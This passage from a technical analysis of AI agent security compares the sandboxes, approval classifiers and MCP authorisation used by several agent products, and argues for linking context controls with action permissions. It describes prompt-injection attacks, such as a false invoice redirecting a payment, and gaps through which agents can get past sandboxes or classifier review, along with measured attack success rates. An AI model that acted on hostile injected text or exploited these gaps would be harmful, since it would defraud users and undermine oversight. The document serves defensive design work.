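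Users give up a lot of functionality for this protection. Search results may be out of date or missing, and OpenAI's shopping and personal finance features stop working. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users also can't combine Lockdown Mode with Developer Mode, and concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. People with personal accounts can turn the protection off for a single chat, which reduces the inconvenience but leaves that chat exposed.

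### Coding agents: sandboxes around commands

Claude Code and Codex run commands on a developer's computer, where a mistake can delete files or publish passwords. Anthropic originally had Claude Code ask before most actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. This suggests that the prompts rarely changed what happened, but it doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests may have deserved approval.

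Anthropic therefore introduced a sandbox in which commands can run without individual approval. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84 percent. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

The sandbox restricts both files and network connections because either restriction is much weaker without the other. An agent that can read a developer's login keys and connect to any server can send the keys to an attacker. An agent that has no network access but can change any file may be able to alter the system and gain a connection.

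The two products have different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands may write | Working folder, temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network access from the sandbox | Only hosts that someone has approved, or the classifier in auto mode | Off |
| Model that can review actions for the user | Classifier, active from the start in terminal sessions | Reviewer agent, if the user selects it |

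Anthropic claims less for its sandbox in its current documentation than in its 2025 announcement, where it promised that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords. The network filter checks the destination's name but not the contents of encrypted traffic, so a command that can reach a broad site such as github.com may be able to publish data there. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it outside, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves this second attempt.

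The sandbox also covers only shell commands, which are text commands that start other programs. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. Conversely, UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe a rule that stops the Read tool from reading a developer's login keys but doesn't stop a shell command from printing them. The sandbox can stop that command, but only if the developer turns it on.

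Codex has a feature in beta that comes closer to a single policy. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles, each of which sets both the files that commands may read or change and the network destinations they may reach. For example, a profile could let Codex edit a project but not read its password files, and let it connect to only two sites. But the profile doesn't track what Codex has read, so if it allows Codex to read outsiders' bug reports and post on a public site, a hostile report can still influence what Codex posts.

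Codex takes the same precaution as Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that web searches return cached results by default, which reduces the model's exposure to injections on live pages. OpenAI's account of running Codex internally says that the company keeps live search off in its own managed setup and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar site.

### Approval by a second model

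A developer can also let another model approve actions. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. With some exceptions, it handles each action in this order:

1. Permission rules decide any action they match.
2. Actions that only read, and edits in the working folder, go ahead without review.
3. A classifier, which is a separate language model, reviews most other actions.
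4. If it blocks one, Claude receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user has to approve actions again.

Auto mode also has a safeguard on what the agent reads. Software scans each tool result before it enters the context and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. In the design Anthropic describes, the warning goes to the agent, but the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. So a suspicious document doesn't make the classifier stricter about what the agent does next.

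Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier so that hostile text can't mislead it. It also withholds Claude's own explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. As a result, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the accounts assistant ran in auto mode, the classifier would see the employee's request and a payment to an account, but not the invoice or the register entry. A company could partly fix this with a hook, a routine the company writes that runs after a tool call and can add a note for the classifier. The hook could compare the account with the register and report whether they match, although it would be safer for the payment service itself to reject a mismatch.

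Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first flagged.

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
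| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode far less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. The middle row covers only 52 cases, so its true error rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since changed the default model behind the classifier, so current rates may differ.

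In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that an action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Treating the request as permission to do that is the same mistake as treating an employee's request to pay an invoice as permission to change the supplier's bank details.

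In Codex, by contrast, the reviewer agent sees relevant tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It could therefore notice that an account number came from a stranger's email, but the same email might also contain text meant to influence its decision. The agent reviews only actions that would already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so it would not review a harmful edit inside the project folder.

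Handing work to a sub-agent carries the same risk of boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in groups of CaMeL agents. Claude Code's classifier checks the task before the sub-agent starts and reviews the sub-agent's work at the end. If the final review finds something suspicious, the main agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a warning attached.

The Next Web reports that outside researchers hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code. All three companies paid rewards but published no advisories.

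### Instructions and settings in project files

A development team can put instructions such as "never publish a release without review" in a project file, CLAUDE.md. Claude reads this file as text, so it may not follow the instructions. In auto mode the classifier also reads the file, so a violation is more likely to be noticed, but both models still have to interpret the wording. The team can instead store permission settings with the project's code, and Anthropic's harness will enforce them for every developer on the project.

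Claude Code treats a limit the user states in conversation similarly to an instruction file. If the user writes "don't push", meaning don't send changes to the shared code, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. Claude can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and compaction can remove it from there, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her email. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

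An agent that can edit its settings could give itself more permissions. Claude Code's sandbox therefore prevents commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, and Codex makes its own settings folder read-only. Both products treat files that the agent could otherwise write, and that the harness later reads, as part of the permission system.

### What the Model Context Protocol authorises

The accounts assistant might reach its mailbox, the supplier register and the bank through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol includes authorisation rules for tool servers that agents contact over the web. They build on OAuth 2.1, the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one app access another. Connecting to the register would work roughly as follows:

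1. The harness contacts the register's server, which refuses the request and indicates where to get authorisation.
2. The employee signs in and agrees to certain scopes, meaning kinds of access, such as reading supplier entries.
3. An authorisation server issues a token, a temporary digital key for this server and these scopes.
4. The harness sends the token with every request, and the register's server checks it before answering.

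In simplified form, a server accepts a request r with a token k if

valid(k) and audience(k) = this server and scope(r) ∈ scopes(k)

These rules set who may connect, to which server and with what kind of access. A token for the register won't work at the bank, so a dishonest register server can't use it to make payments. The rules are optional, and a tool server that runs on the user's own computer normally gets its credentials another way.

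None of the conditions concerns what the agent has read. Suppose the assistant has one token for reading email and another for making payments. If the false invoice deceives it, the bank's server still receives a valid token with a correctly formed request. Each server has enforced its own rules, but neither can detect how the two requests are connected. A scope that allowed payments only to registered suppliers would stop the fraud, if the bank's server offered one and kept its own list of accounts.

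Some harnesses add checks of their own. Codex always asks for approval if a tool's description marks it as destructive. But the tool's provider writes that description, so a careless or dishonest provider can leave the mark out. In Claude Code, tool servers on the user's computer run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

### How the four compare

| | What limits reading | What limits acting | Does one depend on the other during a task? | Who sets the rule |
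|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Relevant origins | Read-writable origins, critic and confirmations | Partly: Chrome blocks actions based on text it recognises as an injection | Google, with decisions by the gating function and the user |
| Lockdown Mode | Cached pages | Disabled features and limits on apps | No | The user or a company administrator |
| Claude Code and Codex | File rules, plus cached search in Codex | Sandbox, permission rules and approvals | Partly: Codex's reviewer can take tool results into account | The developer or a company administrator |
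| Model Context Protocol | Scopes for reading data | Scopes for operations | No | The server's operator, with the user's consent |

Unlike Fides, none of the four products automatically withdraws a permission because the agent has read an outsider's text. Chrome and Codex can respond to what the agent reads, but only after a model detects a problem. That model may miss the simplest false invoice, because it contains no instruction.

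In August 2026 an article in SC Media claimed that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Claude Code's current documentation is consistent with this. The model that reads tool results also chooses the next call, and the documentation doesn't describe a mechanism for tracking the source of each argument. OpenAI's documentation of Codex doesn't describe one either. For the other four harnesses it named, the article is the only source for the claim. Chrome has borrowed the idea of keeping untrusted text away from a trusted component, but its planner still reads web pages before deciding what to do.

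CaMeL would be particularly hard to fit into a coding agent, because its planner relies on documented tool results, while a coding agent may run almost any command, including programs it has just written.

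## Should context control and action permissions be designed as one system?

The accounts assistant's retrieval filter has rules about which documents an employee may read, and its payment service has rules about which payments the assistant may make. Neither has a rule about paying an account number that came from a document. The argument for designing the two sets of controls together starts from this gap:

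1. The risk of an action depends on a pair: what the action does, and which source the information behind it came from.
2. Separate controls can't judge the pair, because context controls deal only with sources and action permissions only with actions.
3. The two therefore need a common policy and a common record of what the agent has read.

David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in a commentary for SC Media that an identity system can't determine whether a tool result should enter the model's context, and that a gateway that passes traffic between systems may lack the business rule that makes an action unsafe. He wants controls based on the question "Should we use this data here, by this agent, for this action?" The commentary includes no test results.

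### Does risk depend on source and action together?

The premise about pairs is sound for most of what the assistant does. Suppose the company wants the register to set the payee's account and the invoice to set the payment reference. With independent controls, it can choose a set of sources S that the assistant may use and a set of fields F that the assistant may fill. The combinations it permits are then

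S × F

which means every source in S paired with every field in F. To get the two combinations it wants, the company has to put both the register and the invoice in S, and both the account and the reference in F. But then the invoice may also set the account, which is how the fraudster gets paid. No choice of S and F permits the two legitimate combinations without the fraudulent one.

A plain permission is enough for some actions. The company would never want the assistant to empty its bank account, whatever the source of the request, and looking up a purchase order is safe after reading almost anything. The pair also doesn't fully determine the risk. For example, the assistant paid twice because a filter hid a credit note, even though every value in the payment came from a proper source.

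### Can separate controls handle the pair?

A company can often remove a dangerous combination of context and action by changing the action, so the claim that separate controls can't handle the pair is too strong. For example, the rule that looks up the payee's account from the order prevents an invoice from supplying one, so the payment service doesn't need a record of what the assistant has read.

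This remedy requires a trusted record that holds the right value, and many actions have none. For example, no register lists the sentences that the assistant may write to Supplier A. An email's safety depends on whether it draws on Supplier B's prices, which the email service can't work out from the recipient's address. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes the general case, in which an agent reads an internal document and then writes to an outsider. Both actions are permitted, so a check that treats each call separately passes both. The separate guards in the IntentCap test failed for a similar reason.

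Zhou and Zhang describe the rules in *ToolFence* (2026) as stating both which tools an agent may use and which sources may fill their arguments. In the paper's example, a poisoned tool result leads an agent to propose paying someone called Mallory and sending her data. The system blocks both calls because it has issued no permission for that recipient, and the original payment to Alice goes ahead.

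### Joint analysis or joint design?

The common policy and record that this argument supports can mean several things. The least demanding is joint analysis, in which the people who set the reading rules and the payment rules work through the risky pairs together before the agent goes into use. This may be all the company needs for payments, because it produces a fixed rule that the payment service can enforce alone.

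For emails to suppliers, the set of safe recipients changes as the assistant reads, so some information about what it has read has to reach the email service while the task is running. The retrieval service can label the price list and the email service can check the label, so the two can still be separate programs run by different teams. The link can also be as coarse as Chrome's origin sets, which limit which websites an agent can read and which it can act on.

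The premises therefore support analyzing context control and action permissions together for any agent that both reads untrusted content and acts. They also support a record shared by both controls for actions whose proper content nobody can look up, but they don't support merging the controls into one component.

### How a restriction gets lost between systems

Zhou and Zhang give a separate reason to examine the controls together. A user's permission usually changes form several times before it takes effect. It may begin as a written policy, become a credential, and end as a check in an outside service. In their mail credential example, the policy correctly lets the agent send only summary S to Alice, but the credential lets it send any mail.

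They state the condition that would rule this out as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives the effects this implementation allows, α translates those effects back into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires every effect the implementation allows to be one the policy permits. Here ⟦P⟧ contains only "send S to Alice", but the mail credential also allows "send S to Bob", so the condition fails.

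The condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because it concerns what the agent could do. A log with no violations therefore doesn't prove that the condition holds. An implementation that blocks some or all permitted emails still satisfies the condition, so a company has to measure lost work separately.

The accounts assistant can lose a restriction in the same way. An employee approves a payment of 1,840 euros to Supplier A for one order. If the harness turns this approval into a bank key that works for any payment up to 5,000 euros, the bank will accept a different payee. The bank, or something in front of it, has to check the supplier and the order.

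A program can verify the condition automatically if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a suitably limited rule language, the translation α lists every effect that might occur where it is uncertain, and the agent has no route to the outside that bypasses the checks. For this, Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe what each tool may read, send and change. Someone has to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company without any change to its name or arguments.

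The example is about sending mail, but the condition also applies to what an agent reads. If an employee who may not open the steel contracts can get a price from the assistant's notes, the implementation allows a read that the policy forbids. Compaction causes the same kind of failure when it weakens a user's rule.

This is a good argument for making someone responsible for the whole chain, but a weaker one for a single system. The translation α is needed because the parts describe the world in different terms. Merging the company's own controls wouldn't change that, since the bank and the mail provider would keep their own credentials and checks.

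### The case for keeping the controls apart

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still use. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping a design as simple and small as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. A payment service that looks up the account and compares the amount with the order is a short program that one person can review. Software that carries labels through retrieval, memory, compaction and sub-agents is much larger, and a mistake anywhere in it could affect the payment.

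Complete mediation, the principle that every access needs a check, can support either separate or joint design. A check at the bank covers every payment, whatever led the model to request it. But reading a contract, saving a note and sending an email are also accesses, and the payment check doesn't cover them.

In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at AWS, argues for a strict, deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only exit is a gateway that enforces these limits. Brooker accepts that careful prompting and context management make an agent succeed more often, but considers them "insufficient for safety". An agent is useful because it finds solutions nobody planned, but that flexibility also makes its behaviour hard to guarantee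 from the inside.

In his example, the boundary allows only one refund per order, up to the original purchase price. The company can then calculate its maximum loss from refunds without considering any particular prompt injection. The rule also still applies if the company changes the model, retrieval system or memory, whereas a control that depends on how one model handles its context would need retesting after each change.

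However, the gateway needs information to apply the rule, namely the original price and a record of earlier refunds. The sample policy in Brooker's post checks only that the request comes from a certain user and that the amount is below 500, so even strict enforcement of that policy would leave both conditions unchecked. Brooker also focuses more on what agents do than on what they disclose, and he presents AWS's own gateway as the implementation.

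Shared labels create a further risk, because one missing label can weaken both the context controls and the permissions that rely on it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that every labelling system depends on whatever assigns the first labels, and they found this step under-specified in all the systems they surveyed. They write that in the deployed form of Fides, a forgotten label defaults to trusted.

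Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a context control misses 5 percent of hostile invoices, and a payment check misses 5 percent of the payments they lead to. If the errors are unrelated, both controls fail together with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or once in 400 attempts. If both controls instead rely on one label that is wrong 5 percent of the time, they fail together once in 20 attempts. Real controls would probably lie somewhere between, because an invoice convincing enough to pass one check may well pass the other.

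Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, warn that a design which merges its parts "inherits the worst failure mode of each". They divide agent governance into discovering agents, identifying them, authorising their actions, recording what happened, and checking what an agent consists of. None of these is context control, so the warning applies only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the two kinds of control fail differently. A payment check that fails has to refuse payments, whereas a broken relevance filter might only make the assistant slower or less accurate. In a merged system, a broken filter could stop payments as well. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that sells such controls, and they describe their paper as a design report, not an evaluation.

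The controls also have different owners. Finance sets payment limits, purchasing maintains the register, and the harness developers adjust retrieval and compaction, perhaps every week. If these were all one policy, a developer who wanted shorter summaries might have to wait for approval from finance.

### What it costs to set rules for pairs

Writing a rule for every pair of source and tool would be laborious. If the assistant had six sources (employees' requests, the register, purchase orders, delivery records, invoices and saved notes) and five tools (record search, mailbox, memory, email and payment), it would need 30 rules.

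| How the company sets the rules | Calculation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| One for each source and one for each tool | 6 + 5 | 11 |
| One for each pair | 6 × 5 | 30 |
| One for each pair of trust level and action class | 2 × 3 | 6 |

The last row uses two trust levels, trusted and untrusted, and three classes of action: looking something up, changing something inside the company, and causing an effect outside it. Untrusted text might be allowed to prompt lookups and to be included in notes that keep its untrusted label, but an employee would have to approve any outside effect it led to.

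The company also has to assign each source to a trust level and each tool to a class, which adds 11 decisions and brings the total to 17. Grouping saves more decisions over setting each pair as the number of sources and tools grows. With 60 sources and 50 tools, there are 110 separate settings or 3,000 pairs, while grouping takes 116 decisions, made up of 110 assignments and the same six rules.

Grouping loses detail, however. The payee's account and the payment reference both belong to an outside effect, so the six rules can't treat them differently. Where the difference matters, someone has to add rules for individual fields, and these accumulate quickly, as they did in the policies for CXI.

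### Three ways to build the assistant's controls

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay Supplier A's invoice and then write to Supplier A about a discount. While doing this, the assistant reads Supplier B's confidential price list. The company needs to avoid paying a false account or revealing B's prices to A.

With independent controls, the retrieval filter admits only what the employee is allowed to read, the payment service pays only registered accounts, and the email service sends only to registered addresses. These controls stop payment of the false invoice but don't protect the prices, because the employee is allowed to read the price list and Supplier A is a registered recipient. The company could forbid all emails to suppliers, or prevent the assistant from reading two suppliers' prices in one session, but either rule would also block legitimate work.

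*Mandato* (2026) describes a central gate, a proxy between agents and the tool servers they reach through the Model Context Protocol. The agent connects to the proxy as though it were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the proxy, so every call and result passes through it. A gate in this position could record that the price list has entered the context and refuse the later email. *Mandato* keeps the part that blocks calls as small as possible and leaves the decision to a separate service, which checks signed mandates, withdrawals and quotas. If a call needs a person's approval, that person sees the call next to the clause that triggered the request.

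Some text, such as what an employee pastes into the conversation or the summaries the harness writes, never passes through such a gate as a tool result. Narisetty and colleagues also note that a layer that handles only tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into a tool call's argument. The layer would have to treat every later call as affected, which would block a lot of legitimate work.

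The remaining option is to keep separate enforcement points that share a policy and a record of where data came from. The retrieval service labels B's price list "accounts only", and the memory keeps that label on any note based on the list. The email service checks the label against the recipient and blocks the email to Supplier A. The payment service still looks up the account itself.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why checking authorization at several points may be better than checking it at one. A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision than a check close to the resource. A bank, for example, may receive only a valid credential. The paper recommends layers: a guard near the model removes irrelevant tools, an adapter checks arguments, a gateway applies the resource policy, a sandbox limits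 effects on the computer, and the service confirms the final operation. Sharing the provenance record would give the service some of the information it lacks.

### The five-plane architecture

Tallam, in June 2026, proposed an architecture that comes close to this design. It has one "reasoning plane", which makes decisions, and four planes that carry them out: network, identity, endpoint (the computer on which the agent runs) and data. For each proposed action, the reasoning plane considers

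⟨p, π, s, h⟩

where p is the chain of people and agents on whose behalf the agent acts, π is its plan, s is the state of the session, and h is the history of earlier decisions. It then sends an instruction to each of the other planes. The data plane limits what the agent can retrieve, and the identity plane issues a short-lived credential with reduced rights. One decision can thus restrict both reading and acting. A single evidence record holds the decision and what each plane did about it.

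Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, pass it to a person, change its arguments, postpone it, reverse it, or reduce the agent's rights. In the accounts assistant's case, the session state would show that the assistant has read B's price list, so the reasoning plane could withdraw the assistant's right to email Supplier A but still let it write to colleagues.

The architecture is only a partial example of linked enforcement, because Tallam centralizes the decision and has the other planes carry it out. The formula also has no separate place for each argument's source. The session state could hold that information, but somebody would have to add it before the architecture could distinguish between an account number from the register and one from an invoice.

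The evidence so far comes from a small implementation of the decision-making core. Over 5,000 random chains of delegation, it calculated the correct reduced rights every time. Decisions took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible next to a model call. When Tallam replayed a confidential read followed by an email to an outsider, the program reduced the agent's rights as intended. However, the agent and the four enforcement planes were simulated, so the results show that the rules behave as written but don't establish that a real agent would be safe or useful under them. Tallam leaves a test with a live agent to future work. The design also relies on agent software exposing its plan before it acts, and Tallam acknowledges that few products do.

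### What happens when one part is wrong

The three designs differ most clearly when something breaks. Under linked enforcement, the payment service in the table keeps its own rule about registered accounts.

| Fault | Independent controls | Central gate | Linked enforcement points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone labels B's price list as public | No change, since the leak was already possible | The prices can go to Supplier A | The prices can go to Supplier A |
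| The payment rule about registered accounts is missing | The false invoice gets paid | A label rule may still stop the payment | A label rule may still stop the payment |
| The control is unavailable | Only the affected tool stops | The whole assistant stops | Emails that need the shared record stop, while payments can continue |
| An attacker takes over the control | One tool is exposed | Every tool is exposed | The shared policy fails, but the payment rule still holds |
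| The record of a read arrives late | No shared record exists | Unlikely, as one component records and checks | The email may leave before the label arrives |

A failure in a central gate affects more of the system than a failure anywhere else. Tallam calls a takeover of the reasoning plane "catastrophic" and offers detection as the remedy. Because the plane's decisions are deterministic, an auditor can rerun the recorded inputs and look for mismatches, but the money may already be gone by then.

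Late records are a particular problem for linked enforcement. Tallam's default is to block an action if a required plane fails to carry out its instruction. For low-stakes actions, slow checks may finish after the action and trigger a reversal. But nobody can recall an email that contains a competitor's prices, so the assistant's email service would have to wait for the record before sending it.

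Faults may also go unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their own system checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready, because the status depended on the absence of errors. A company could guard against this by regularly sending a payment request that should fail and raising an alarm if it succeeds.

The table suggests a way to limit the damage from a shared mistake. Each enforcement point keeps its own minimum rule, and the shared policy may only narrow it:

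permitted = local ∩ shared ⊆ local

Here "local" is the set of actions the payment service allows on its own, and "shared" is the set the common policy allows. A wrong label can then block a legitimate payment or remove an extra layer of protection, but it can't authorise a payment to an unregistered account. For emails, where the local rule is weak, the company still depends heavily on the label.

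### An experiment that would decide the matter

Arguments about failure can't show how often each failure happens or what the protection costs. A suitable experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks under five conditions:

- no controls
- context controls alone
- action permissions alone
- both, set independently
- both, linked by a shared policy and a record of provenance

The last two conditions matter most, and the comparison is fair only if the independent controls are good. Researchers would have to give both versions the rule that payments go to registered accounts. Otherwise the linked version might perform better because its designers had thought harder about risky pairs, which would be a benefit of joint analysis rather than of the link.

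The attacker should know each set of controls, adapt to it, and have the same number of attempts in every condition. The protocol by Narisetty and colleagues is a useful starting point. It calls for attack texts optimised against the deployed check, attempts to fake provenance and to deceive the person who gives approvals, and searches for indirect leaks. It measures attack success, completed tasks, approvals requested and added delay.

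Harm should also include mistakes that involve no attacker, such as a duplicate payment made because a credit note was hidden from the agent. Zhou and Zhang would specify in advance which effects each task permits, so that any plan that stays within them passes. They also recommend measuring the permissions an agent didn't use, since it can finish a task safely while holding far more authority than it needs. To test the concern that both controls could fail together, researchers could deliberately mislabel a small share of the sources.

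If H is the rate of harm, the benefit of the link is

d = H(independent) − H(linked)

This number means little unless the linked and independent versions also complete similar numbers of tasks and require similar numbers of approvals. A linked system could halve harm by referring every payment to an employee, but that only shifts the work to staff. If d is near zero, joint analysis is enough. If d is large for emails and near zero for payments, the company should link only the controls on emails. If mislabelled sources make the linked version worse than the independent one, the worry about a common labeller is justified.

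The experiment would need about 2,300 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 2 to 1 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

### The closest existing tests

Narisetty and colleagues ran part of their protocol on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in three AgentDojo environments. They averaged the results over three runs.

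| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack presented the harmful step as already authorised by the user, to get Progent's policy model to permit it. It did no better than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The study covers only action permissions, with no context control for comparison.

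*ARGUS* (2026) compares defences that alter the text, such as markers around outside content, with defences that restrict execution, such as a tool list derived from the user's request. It measures attack success, completed tasks, refusals and token use. But it evaluates these defences as alternatives, so its results can't show what linking two of them would add. The test of PACE with each check removed is better suited to that question, though both checks examine tool calls.

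The nearest match is *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026). Cheng and Tsao sent 22,899 attack emails from a public challenge to an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini. The agent's task was to summarise emails, but it also had a tool for sending them. Of the attack emails, 649 succeeded, and Cheng and Tsao then tried the same 649 on three defended versions of the agent. The first split the work between a reader, which could open emails but not send them, and an actor, which could send emails but received only the reader's summary. The second kept a single agent and made it write its summary in fixed fields. The third combined both defences.

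| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| Fixed fields only | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents only | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents and fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

The success rate was 100 percent because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already worked. If the model's responses vary between runs, some of the 649 attacks would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The difference between two successful attacks and none is also too small to show that the fixed fields helped once the agents were separate.

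The main limitation of this evidence on joint design is that splitting the agent changes both kinds of control at once. The reader loses a permission and the actor can no longer see the raw email, so the experiment doesn't test action permissions alone or compare independent controls with linked ones. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks adapted to their defence, and they report no figures for completed tasks or approvals. Summarising emails doesn't require sending any, so removing the sending tool would have stopped all 649 attacks without affecting the task.

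With both defences in place, injected content still reached the reader's summary in 63.7 percent of cases, although the actor never obeyed it. The accounts assistant couldn't ignore its summary so easily, because it would need the invoice details to make a payment. If the fraudster's account number appeared in the correct field of the summary, the assistant would have no instruction to resist, and a test that counts only unauthorised emails would record the run as safe.
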